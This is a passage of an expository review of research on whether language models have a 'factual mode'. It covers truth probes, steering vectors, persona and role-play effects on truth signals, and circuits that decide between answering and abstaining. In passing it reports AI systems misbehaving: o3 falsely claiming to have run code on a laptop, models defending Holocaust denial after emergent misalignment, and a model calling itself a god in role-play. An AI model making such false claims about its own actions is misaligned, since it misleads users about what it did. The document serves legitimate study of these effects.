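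Suppose a source makes two statements, each about which of ten languages somebody speaks. Both statements are correct 90% of the time. Otherwise, the source picks both languages at random. The model has already memorised the correct languages and has to predict the second statement.

If the model ignores the state of the source, its best prediction gives the correct language a probability of 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91 and each of the nine wrong ones 0.01. Its expected loss, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is

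−0.91 ln 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.50

If the model can determine with certainty whether the source is reliable or guessing, its loss is 0 when the source is reliable and ln 10 ≈ 2.30 when the source is guessing. The source guesses 10% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.23.

A real model would have to infer from the first statement whether the source is reliable or guessing. A wrong statement means the source is guessing, and a correct one raises the chance that it is reliable from 90% to about 99%.

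| What the model uses | Probability it gives the correct language | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the source | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| The first statement | 0.99 if that statement was correct, 0.10 if not | 0.28 |
| The state itself | 1 if the source is reliable, 0.10 if not | 0.23 |

A single earlier statement therefore provides most of the possible gain, and cross-entropy training favours a model that checks it.

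Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very small model on data of this kind to see how it would do the checking. In their simplest version, the numbers representing a person and those representing the stated language partly cancel out when the two match, which leaves a list of smaller numbers overall. The model then rescales every list to the same overall size. When the numbers are small, rescaling magnifies whatever else is in the list, including the prediction for the second statement, so a correct first statement makes that prediction more confident. In a version with more trainable parts, the model memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500.

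Larger models show some of the same behaviour. Pythia-6.9B is an open model with published checkpoints, which are copies of its weights saved during training. At step 20,000 it could complete 66% of the test facts, and a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true scored 0.75. By the end of training, these figures had risen to 88% and 0.83. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling creates the signal in Pythia, so the evidence supports their general idea better than their particular mechanism.

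Llama 3 8B also had to complete a sentence about somebody's language. The probability of the correct language was about 4.5 times as high after two true sentences as after two false ones. This effect is closer to a factual mode than any probe score, because the preceding text changed how likely the model was to state a fact correctly while the weights stayed the same.

One of the theory's two weak points is the evidence that false statements cluster in real text. This evidence comes from a collection of news articles in which about 2.1% of events were labeled "certainly false", and pairs of these events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. A true sentence such as "the minister did not resign" would produce a "false" event, so the count is weak evidence about false claims.

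In the theory, "true" means whatever the training text most often says about a subject. A model that learned the signal this way would treat a misconception as true if it were popular enough.

### What sounds true and what is true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested whether models can distinguish truth from plausibility. They gave a model claims labelled true or false, in which every true claim sounded true and every false claim, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", sounded false. Then they asked it about true claims that sound false, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year on Mercury", and about common misconceptions. A model that had learned from the examples to label claims by how they sound would get these wrong.

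Wen and colleagues repeated the test on many checkpoints of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models. A model might do well at one checkpoint, badly at a later one, and well again after that. They call this "mode-hopping", and they found it in several other tests too. The most dramatic example was in arithmetic, where the answers to the example questions ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the correct answer to the test question broke the pattern. OLMo3-32B got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout pretraining.

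Mode-hopping is not evidence that a model enters and leaves a factual mode. It was observed across training checkpoints, each with different weights, and the arithmetic scores above are separated by 20 billion tokens of training. Someone chatting with a finished model uses one fixed set of weights, so the experiment doesn't show a model switching modes between answers. A checkpoint also doesn't seem to be in a single state for all tasks. In a test with reversed labels, the correlation between a model's results on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43.

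Wen and colleagues suspect that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the weights, and that recent training data determines which one prevails. In a small experiment that supports this idea, continued training on selected data could stabilise either behaviour in the arithmetic test. A result about truth signals from one checkpoint may therefore not hold for the next, even if both checkpoints have the same benchmark scores.

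### Steering

A probe can read information that the model never uses. One can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its tyres, but muffling the noise would not slow the car down. To find out whether a truth direction affects the output, researchers add it to the activations while the model is answering, which is known as steering:

h′ = h + εv, where v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average of the activations for truthful answers, μ₋ is the average for untruthful ones, and ε sets the strength.

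Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced a well-known version, inference-time intervention, in 2023. It uses probes to select attention heads, the components of a layer that move information between tokens, and then steers those heads. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept the steering vectors but chose the heads with a more complex classifier and steered the most relevant ones more strongly. The table shows some of the paper's results comparing the methods on TruthfulQA. Each figure is the percentage of multiple-choice questions on which the model gave the true answer the highest probability.

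| Model | No steering | 2023 method | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.9 | 32.9 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 38.6 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 30.7 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 40.2 | 24.5 | 44.4 |

The 2023 method helped the oldest of these models and harmed the other three. Zhan and colleagues think the reason may be a newer design in which attention heads share part of their computation. REAL improved all four, but its reported gain of "up to 81.5%" is relative to the 2023 method on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a model that method had badly damaged. Compared with the unsteered model, the gain is about four percentage points.

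Too much steering can make a model less truthful. When Zhan and colleagues steered all 1,024 heads of Llama 2 7B Chat at a fixed strength, its score fell to 17.8%, from 28.5% without steering. So the direction affects answers, but only within limits. Changing answers by adding numbers to the model's activations also doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction.

Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the difference in log-probability between the right answer and a wrong one of the same type. Narrow directions, each taken from one kind of material, raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which improves the odds of the right answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The narrow directions had their largest effect where the right answer was already much more probable than the wrong one, and almost none where the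 wrong answer was more probable, so they did not correct the model's mistakes. Ravfogel and colleagues raised the probability of correct answers in Llama 3 8B, even after false sentences, but their direction came from the same kind of fact that they tested.

The largest effects came from steering a model towards a source of evidence rather than towards truth. Zhan and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B documents that contradicted its stored knowledge. Steering towards the document raised the share of answers that matched it from 43% to 80%. Steering towards stored knowledge raised the share that matched stored knowledge from 27% to 49%. This steering acts as a switch, since the experimenter can reverse the effect and the weights stay the same. It controls which source the answer depends on but doesn't identify which source is correct.

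### From a signal to a mode

These results count against the claim, in the strong form of the single-process argument, that truth makes no difference to what a model computes. Some activations vary with the truth of familiar statements, and changing those activations can change the model's answers. But the results don't establish that a model has a factual mode, because that would be a way of producing statements, and a truth probe only measures a property of the statements themselves.

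Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true because it is true in Tolkien's novel, and probes trained on real-world facts also worked on such fictional truths. We therefore can't tell from a high probe reading whether the model is reporting on the world or on a book. To detect a factual mode, a probe would have to distinguish a sentence in a story from the same sentence in a factual answer, without relying on the wording of the prompt.

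A model can also have a clear truth signal without using it, much as reinforcement learning led the model in Liang and colleagues' simulated shop to rely less on its own estimates. In a factual mode, what the model asserts would have to depend closely on the signal. In free generation, that dependence could be weak even if the signal was just as easy to read. An experiment on the mode itself would have to change the dependence without changing the signal. It would also have to account for the effects of role-play on the signal, and for questions on which the model has no answer to mark as true or false.

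Poulis and colleagues found roughly the kind of internal difference a factual mode would involve. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the direction for the statement alone. Differently worded instructions to judge a statement produced similar directions, so the change was not just a response to particular words. Adding an instruction also improved some transfer. At layer 25, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without an instruction, but scored 0.96 with one. Asking these models to judge truth seems to put them into a different internal state than when they simply process a sentence. Poulis and colleagues did not examine what the models went on to write, so it remains unknown whether the models' assertions depend more on the facts in that state.

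## How the role a model plays changes its factual signals

Pretraining text comes from many kinds of speaker, and a model has to continue each kind's text differently to predict it well. A persona is the character or kind of speaker whose text the model is producing. On one account, a factual mode is a persona in which the model infers from the prompt that a careful, well-informed person is speaking and continues the text as that person would.

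### Truthfulness as a kind of speaker

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models can separate true from false statements because they learn to group accurate sources together. Each source in the training text, such as the BBC or a conspiracy site, has its own beliefs and style. Accurate sources share other features, such as formal wording, so a model can group them and then predict what a source will claim about a subject even if it has never seen that source write about it. A later theory by Ravfogel and colleagues requires only that true statements tend to appear together, and the persona hypothesis offers a reason why they would.

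The idea can be written as a weighted average over personas:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(persona | prompt) × p(answer | persona, prompt)

Suppose (the figures are invented) that careful writers produce 80% of the text about vaccines and call them safe 95% of the time, while hoaxers produce the other 20% and call them safe 10% of the time. After a neutral question, the model gives "safe" a probability of 78% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10). If a user instead asks "What are they hiding about vaccines?", and this wording is ten times as common among hoaxers as among careful writers, the probability of the hoaxer persona rises to about 71%. The probability of "safe" then falls to about 34%, although the model's stored knowledge is the same.

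Joshi and colleagues restrict the hypothesis to falsehoods that the training text supports. The hypothesis doesn't cover an invented birthday, because no group of writers believes that date is correct.

Their first evidence came from Alpaca, an early assistant model. They trained probes to predict whether Alpaca would answer a TruthfulQA question truthfully, using its activations from before it generated any of the answer. The best probe reached an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 65%, and the score rose as the model processed more of the question. This fits the hypothesis, but many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and the probe may have detected that assumption rather than a kind of speaker.

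They also fine-tuned Alpaca on true or false answers to some of the questions and tested it on questions that shared no facts with those. The table gives the percentage of answers that human raters judged truthful on TruthfulQA and on a separate set of misconceptions.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA | Other misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 54.2 |
| True answers | 58.0 | 59.4 |
| False answers | 6.7 | 30.7 |
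| Ordinary trivia | 15.2 | 45.3 |

An automated judge measured a larger rise on TruthfulQA, from 39% to 74%. The model can't have learned the answers from the training questions, and practice on ordinary trivia didn't help, so something more general must have changed. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that "No" is often the right answer on TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned to reject whatever a question assumes instead of becoming more truthful. On the separate misconceptions, the gain was only five percentage points, well within the margin of error of about ten. The harm from training on false answers carried over much more clearly.

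Joshi and colleagues tested whether the training text has to contain groups of truthful speakers by training a tiny model on equations from made-up speakers. Each operation had a true and a false meaning. For example, op might truly mean addition, making op(3, 2) equal 5, and falsely mean subtraction, making it 1. Truthful speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time on every operation, and untruthful speakers at most 20%. When the model was given a new speaker who was truthful on three operations, it also predicted true answers from that speaker on a fourth. In another version of the data, each training speaker was truthful about a different set of operations. The model then predicted false answers on the fourth operation even for the most truthful new speaker.

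Probes on this small model's activations just before it replied recovered the true answer 92 to 100% of the time and the false one 79 to 96%, whichever kind of speaker the model was imitating. They recovered the answer to an unrelated operation at most 48% of the time. Joshi and colleagues infer that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the persona. If large models do the same, fine-tuning for truthfulness would only have to change which answer they output. But every equation in the synthetic data came with its speaker's name, and both answers were equally easy to compute. Neither is true of ordinary text.

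### The assistant as a persona

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, apply the idea to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They describe the chatbot as a character, the Assistant, whose lines the language model writes. In the formal version of the persona selection model, pretraining gives the language model a probability distribution over personas, and post-training updates that distribution. Each training example, an input x paired with a response y, raises the probability of the personas that would have answered x with y. The result is still a distribution, so a conversation can still shift the persona after training.

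This account predicts that narrow training can have broad effects. For instance, fine-tuning a model on old-fashioned names for birds can lead it to claim that the United States has 38 states, because somebody who used those names probably lived in the nineteenth century. Marks and colleagues also expect that rewarding a model during training for replying "I don't know" when asked about its confidential instructions would make the Assistant more willing to lie in general. They recommend rewarding "I can't say" instead, which keeps the instructions secret without a falsehood.

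Some hallucinations are easier to understand on this view, because they would be plausible coming from a human speaker. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* likewise counts making up facts among the changes in a model's character, and traces such changes to patterns in the model's activations.

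Other errors have little to do with the persona. If a character in a novel states that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may want the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. Marks and colleagues think a chatbot miscounts the Rs in "strawberry" for the second kind of reason, since the underlying model probably hasn't learned the number. A factual persona therefore can't supply facts the model lacks. This distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one can blame the model's limits for almost any behaviour that doesn't suit the character. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how complete the theory is.

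The format of a prompt can switch the role a model plays. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as a line in a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. With the chat formatting, the same weights would normally produce a poem. The switch can be incomplete, however, with the Assistant's preferences affecting text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In another test, a user's message told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it would get a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and a harmful task if it landed tails, and broke off before giving the result. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%, while the base model usually gave the two about equal odds.

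### Playing a historical figure

A persona might change only what a model writes, or it might also change the truth signal in its activations. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared the two in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. They used 15 personas from the past, including ten historical figures such as Charles Darwin and five types such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false claims that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Since all the claims are false, a signal that depends only on truth should treat both sets alike.

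The researchers produced the personas in several ways. The lightest methods were a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) describing the character, and up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life. In persona fine-tuning, they trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Character training went further by using a short statement of the character's worldview, training the model to prefer answers that followed it, and having the model practise describing itself as the character. For comparison, they also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, in this case giving bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in general.

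They put the probe readings on a common scale:

calibrated score = (s − s_false) / (s_true − s_false)

Here s is the probe's score for a claim, and s_false and s_true are its average scores for ordinary false and true statements. If those averages are −2 and 2, a claim that scores −1 has a calibrated score of 0.25. The lift is the change in the calibrated score after training.

Two further tests measured the model's behaviour. In one, the experimenters started a conversation in which the model had already made the claim, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows how often the model defended the claim and how often it reasoned from it.

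| Training | Lift, Llama | Defended, Llama | Reasoned from it, Llama | Lift, Qwen | Defended, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% | +0.04 | 17% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% | +0.089 | 42% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% | +0.15 | 43% |

After persona fine-tuning, Llama gave the character's identity in 98% of test replies. But it usually backed down when challenged on the character's mistaken beliefs, often without dropping the character. For example, it could keep speaking as Darwin while giving up belief in the aether. When a claim was accepted at the time and is still true, Llama defended it in 65% of cases.

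The lifts are not strictly comparable. The figure for character training is the rise for believed claims minus the rise for rejected ones, measured at layer 30 in Llama. The figure for emergent misalignment is a rise with nothing subtracted, measured at layer 56 on different claims, such as denials of the Holocaust. The two persona methods can be compared more fairly at layer 56, where believed claims gained 0.201 relative to rejected ones after character training and lost 0.029 after persona fine-tuning, so character training still ranks higher. But the size of the effect depends heavily on the probe. With the original model's probe instead of one retrained on the new model, the gain from character training was only about 0.04, and recalibrating the original probe raised it to 0.39.

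How often the misaligned models defended their claims also needs careful interpretation, because they defended false claims of every kind, including harmless ones, which Sturgeon and colleagues call a general rigidity. The probe readings were more selective. In Llama, the lift was 0.29 for historical denial and 0.01 for ordinary factual falsehoods, so even the training that changed the signal most barely changed it for everyday facts.

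The system prompt matters most for a factual mode, because it leaves the weights unchanged and a user can remove it. It produced the right identity in every test reply. On the raw probe scale at layer 30, it lowered the average score by 0.91 for claims the persona believed and by 1.88 for claims the persona rejected. Chat formatting shifts all the raw scores, so only the difference between the two groups is informative. At layer 56, that difference favoured the believed claims for all 15 personas. Playing Darwin therefore affects the signal for Darwin's beliefs, but not enough for the aether's existence to score as true. Part of the effect doesn't depend on the particular person. When the researchers supplied biographical facts from the other personas, the gap in Llama was still 0.67, compared with 0.88 with the matching facts.

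### When a conversation reverses the signal

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They asked yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each possible answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They summarised the probe's readings with a factuality margin:

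margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

φ is the probe's score for an answer, and aᵢ⁺ and aᵢ⁻ are the correct and wrong answers to question qᵢ. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are swapped, it adds −5. A negative total means the probe scores wrong answers higher than correct ones on average.

Lampinen and colleagues began with opposite day. The prompt told the model to give the opposite of the real answer and included two examples, in one of which the model said the Fortune 500 companies were in Antarctica. After this prompt, the margin for new questions turned negative. The probe may have been measuring which answer a well-behaved assistant should give rather than which answer is true, since the two are the same in an ordinary conversation. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on examples from both situations,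 so that it had to pick out the true answer on opposite day as well.

They used the new probe while replaying two conversations that other models had written. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, a model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The model's accuracy followed a similar pattern, as the table shows.

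| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The chakra questions give a clearer result than the consciousness questions, because whether a model is conscious is disputed. On the chakra questions, the model went from mostly right to always wrong, but it still answered 95% of the general questions correctly in the same conversation.

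The changes could also reverse. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the signal swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking. When the researchers added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin moved back towards the correct answers but did not become positive. Lampinen and colleagues interpret these reversals as role-play, not a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

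Stories had much less effect. After the model had supposedly written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the signal for questions about that civilisation hardly moved. A story in which a language model with the same name became conscious had somewhat more effect, but still far less than the conversation about consciousness.

The evidence comes from only a few conversations, mainly with one model. The 12-billion-weight version of Gemma behaved similarly, but the 4-billion-weight version changed little. Qwen3 14B reproduced only the opposite-day result, because it was already answering the consciousness questions at about chance level. The main probe reads activations after the answer appears, so it can't show that the signal caused the answer. A separate steering experiment used activations from just before the answer. On the chakra questions, a direction that pushed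 the model towards "yes" in an empty prompt pushed it towards "no" after the conversation. On the consciousness questions, the direction had much the same effect in both settings. A researcher who found a steering direction for a factual mode would therefore have to test it throughout a conversation.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Role-play barely changed the truth signal in one study and reversed it in the other. The experiments differed in several ways, any of which could have affected the results.

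| | Sturgeon and colleagues | Lampinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they compared | False claims the persona would accept and false claims it would reject | The right and wrong answers to the same question |
| Where they read activations | The last token of a statement in the user's turn | The "Yes" or "No" in the model's turn |
| How they induced the role | A description, examples or training | A dialogue in which the model had already taken the position |

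The most important difference is probably how the role came about. Darwin's system prompt described his style and what he could have known but didn't mention the aether, so the model had to infer what Darwin thought of it. In the chakra conversation, the model's earlier replies had already endorsed the claims at issue, so it could predict the next answer just by staying consistent with them. The stories fit this explanation, because they also put strange claims into the conversation, but the model didn't assert them in its own voice.

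Where the reading is taken could matter because a statement in the user's turn is somebody else's, while a "Yes" in the model's turn is the model's own assertion. A direction read at that "Yes" may partly encode which answer suits the current speaker. But position can't be the whole explanation, because Sturgeon and colleagues' results did not change significantly when they placed the statements in the model's turn.

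They also didn't directly test for a reversal, since you can't tell from claims that are all false whether a right answer has changed places with a wrong one. Their closest test used modern truths that the persona's contemporaries would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived before the 1850s. Prompting did not significantly lower the factual signal for these compared with truths accepted at the time, which suggests that describing a role has a weaker effect than enacting it. However, the two sets of truths were not matched by topic, and the two studies used different models. A direct test would have one model play Darwin defending the aether for several turns, and then read the activations in both positions.

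The reversal may also be specific to certain probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing anti-factual personas, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many failed because they tracked features that merely correlate with truth, but a new probe did separate true from false statements under role-play. If that result holds up, the activations still contain information about whether a statement is true, even when a familiar truth direction points the wrong way.

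### Separate states or local shifts

At the same point in the chakra conversation, the model was almost always right about general science and always wrong about chakras. If factual answering and role-play were two states of the whole model, leaving the factual one should have affected every subject. The shift seems confined to topics on which the role has a position, though the lower accuracy on questions about the model's identity shows that it can spread to neighbouring topics.

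The short opposite-day prompt comes closer to changing the state of the whole model, since it reversed the model's answers on most general facts. But the model must still have been using the right answers, because it scored 11.8% on these balanced questions, where random guessing would give about 50%. Its replies depended on the facts almost as closely as before, only in the opposite direction, so the prompt changed how the model used its knowledge without making that knowledge unavailable. The tiny arithmetic model suggests how this could happen, since both answers were readable before it gave one.

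The inferred speaker therefore seems to affect which claims a model will assert, as the persona account holds. But the evidence does not show that a model has a single factual persona that makes all its assertions more reliable when active. In the chakra conversation, the speaker was nominally the same assistant throughout, but its reliability depended on the subject.

Fiction is the least well understood of the three. Lampinen and colleagues asked their questions after the story had ended, when the model may already have returned to answering as an assistant. The weak effect suggests that a model can leave an explicit fiction easily, which is part of what a factual mode requires. To find out whether writing fiction is a separate internal state, researchers would have to measure the signal during the story, at the sentence that puts a city inside the sun.

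## How a model decides to answer or to say it does not know

Researchers have traced part of the computation that determines whether a model answers or abstains. It is the closest thing to a switch they have found inside language models.

### A default refusal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. When they gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without chat formatting, it continued with "Pickleball". When they asked the same thing in a chat message, it replied that it could not find a sports figure of that name.

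To explain the difference, the researchers built a replacement model that imitates Claude's activations using 30 million features. A feature is a pattern in the activations that often matches something a person can name, such as Texas or a rhyme. They used the replacement model to draw graphs of which features strengthen or weaken which others, then tested the graphs by turning features up or down in Claude itself.

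The graphs suggest that Claude declines to answer by default, which Anthropic calls counter-intuitive in its summary of the study. Features that respond to almost any chat message activate "can't answer" features, which lead the model to begin an apology. The name Michael Batkin also activates features for unfamiliar names, which strengthen the "can't answer" features. Other features push the model towards naming a sport, but too weakly to prevent the apology.

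If the question is about Michael Jordan instead, features specific to him activate "known answer" features. These suppress the can't-answer features, and the model replies "Basketball".

The same mechanism can produce a wrong answer. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The known-answer features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they prevented a refusal. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without this intervention when asked to name a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, whose name did not activate the features.

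Claude's default refusal works roughly like the model in the birthday example that recalled the dates it knew and abstained on the rest, except that it depends partly on whether the person is familiar. When asked for a particular fact about Karpathy, Claude recognized his name and apparently treated that as evidence that it knew the fact. The same mistake might explain why DeepSeek-V3 invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, a researcher whose name appears on many papers.

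Interventions mostly supported this account. Turning up the known-answer features for Michael Batkin made Claude name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down for Michael Jordan sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But turning up the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and most interventions needed high strengths to have any interesting effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave useful results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those. The study therefore shows that such a circuit exists, but not how many of Claude's hallucinations it explains.

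### Familiar and unfamiliar names

More systematic evidence comes from smaller, open models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the cases in between.

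They looked for features using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They gave each feature a separation score:

s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

The score for detecting known names is the share of known names on which a feature is active minus the share of unknown ones, so a feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. The score for detecting unknown names reverses the subtraction. Ferrando and colleagues then ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity and chose the highest, so that a feature for basketball players alone would not qualify. The best features were in the middle layers. One responded to "12 Angry Men" and another to "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist.

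These features also affected whether the models refused to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Turning up the unknown-name feature made the model refuse almost all of them, and changing the weights so that no component could write to that feature reduced refusals sharply. Turning up the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects in larger models were similar but weaker.

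The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not been trained to refuse questions. Their features still controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal for familiar names to a new behaviour. This helps explain how a model can learn to abstain when asked about names that never appeared in its abstention training.

The unknown-name feature also affects recall. Some attention heads normally carry facts from the position of a name to the position where the model writes its answer. These heads attend less to unfamiliar names, and turning up the unknown-name feature weakened their attention to familiar names as well. The feature can therefore make a model less able to retrieve a stored fact, as well as less likely to state it.

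A familiar name is still a poor guide to whether a particular answer will be right. Ferrando and colleagues searched a small Gemma chat model for features that distinguished correct from incorrect answers, and the best one had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature activated on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information. It can help predict mistakes, but a model that relied on it would still give many false answers.

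### Scoring the choice before the answer begins

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights choose between answering and abstaining. It uses three sets of questions, each with answerable and unanswerable examples. Questions are unanswerable in one set because they have no established answer, in another because the supplied passage does not contain the answer, and in the third because one of the several documents needed is missing.

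Before it produces any text, a model has a score, called a logit, for every possible first token. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. They defined the commit-abstain margin as

Δ = z_c − z_a

where z_c is the highest score of any answering token and z_a the highest score of any abstaining token. A positive margin means that the most probable first token begins an answer.

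On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, meaning it scored the best answering token 3.25 higher than the best abstaining token. Because probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the score, the answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable. If the best abstaining token, such as "Unfortunately", had a probability of 2%, the answering token's would be about 52%.

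The margin compares only two tokens, so it can favour abstaining even when the model is more likely to answer. Suppose "I" has a probability of 20% and ten answering tokens have 8% each. The margin is about −0.9, which favours abstaining, but a model that samples its first token would start an answer 80% of the time. This problem didn't arise in the study, because the models always took the most probable token, but it would matter for a chatbot that samples.

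The margin was generally lower for unanswerable questions and separated them from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.81, but 27% of unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. The models differed in which error they made more often. Qwen 3.5 9B started to answer only 11% of the unanswerable questions but declined 45% of the answerable ones, while the 14-billion-weight Ministral model started to answer 36% and declined only 9%.

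### Finding the responsible parts

Attention heads and MLP blocks, which process one token position at a time, both contribute to the final scores, and the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of about 80 promising candidates per model, keeping the model's own weights fixed. A gate of 1 leaves a component's output unchanged, and a gate of 0 removes it.

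1. They adjusted all the gates together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they continued the adjustment with an added pressure to open every gate. Components whose gates stayed mostly closed were labelled abstention-promoting.
3. They went back to the result of step 1 and repeated the adjustment with a pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed mostly open were labelled commitment-promoting.

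The procedure left out components that followed the pressure in both cases. It selected between 2.0% and 11.8% of each model's components, with a median of 5.2%. Together, the selected components reproduced the sign of the full margin in 88% of cases.

Nguyen and colleagues label components as commitment-promoting or abstention-promoting by comparing their contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, so the labels do not show whether a component pushes towards answering or abstaining. In their example, a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it always pushes towards an answer. By the same rule, a component that subtracts 0.3 and 1.5 would count as commitment-promoting, although it always pushes towards abstaining. This may explain the otherwise strange result that removing the commitment-promoting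 components changed 32% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3% the other way.

Nguyen and colleagues mainly attribute unsupported answers to a push towards abstaining that comes too late and is too weak. The best evidence for this doesn't depend on the labels. When they added up the contributions layer by layer, the total rose in favour of answering for about the first 80% of the layers, even on questions where the model eventually abstained. On those questions, the total then fell sharply. On questions the model wrongly answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to reverse the decision.

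However, this total counts only what each component adds directly to the final scores. A middle-layer component could detect an unfamiliar name and influence later components while adding little to the total, as Ferrando and colleagues' features seem to do. The abstention signal may therefore appear in earlier layers than the total suggests and affect the output only in later ones.

A single component can sometimes decide the outcome. Llama 3.2 3B had a margin of +7.94 on a question about whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. One MLP block contributed +8.27, so without that contribution the margin would have been slightly negative.

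Other studies give reasons for caution about localisation. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) could predict a model's preference between answers from individual attention heads, with correlations of up to 0.97, but altering the most predictive heads didn't consistently change the preference more than altering random ones. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that a small set of neurons predicted and influenced hallucinations, but that these neurons were representatives of larger correlated groups. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. These results seem to support the claim that the decision is partly localised, but not that it belongs to one particular set of components.

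### What turning the switch changes

Nguyen and colleagues also tripled the output of the selected components. The table shows average results for the ten models on questions the researchers had not used to find the components.

| Change | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components × 3 | 41.8% | 21.0% |
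| Abstention-promoting components × 3 | 19.7% | 41.5% |

Each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other by a similar amount. Because half of the questions were unanswerable, the two effects offset each other, and about 31% of decisions were wrong in every row. Changing this switch makes a model more or less likely to answer, but does not make it better at deciding when to answer.

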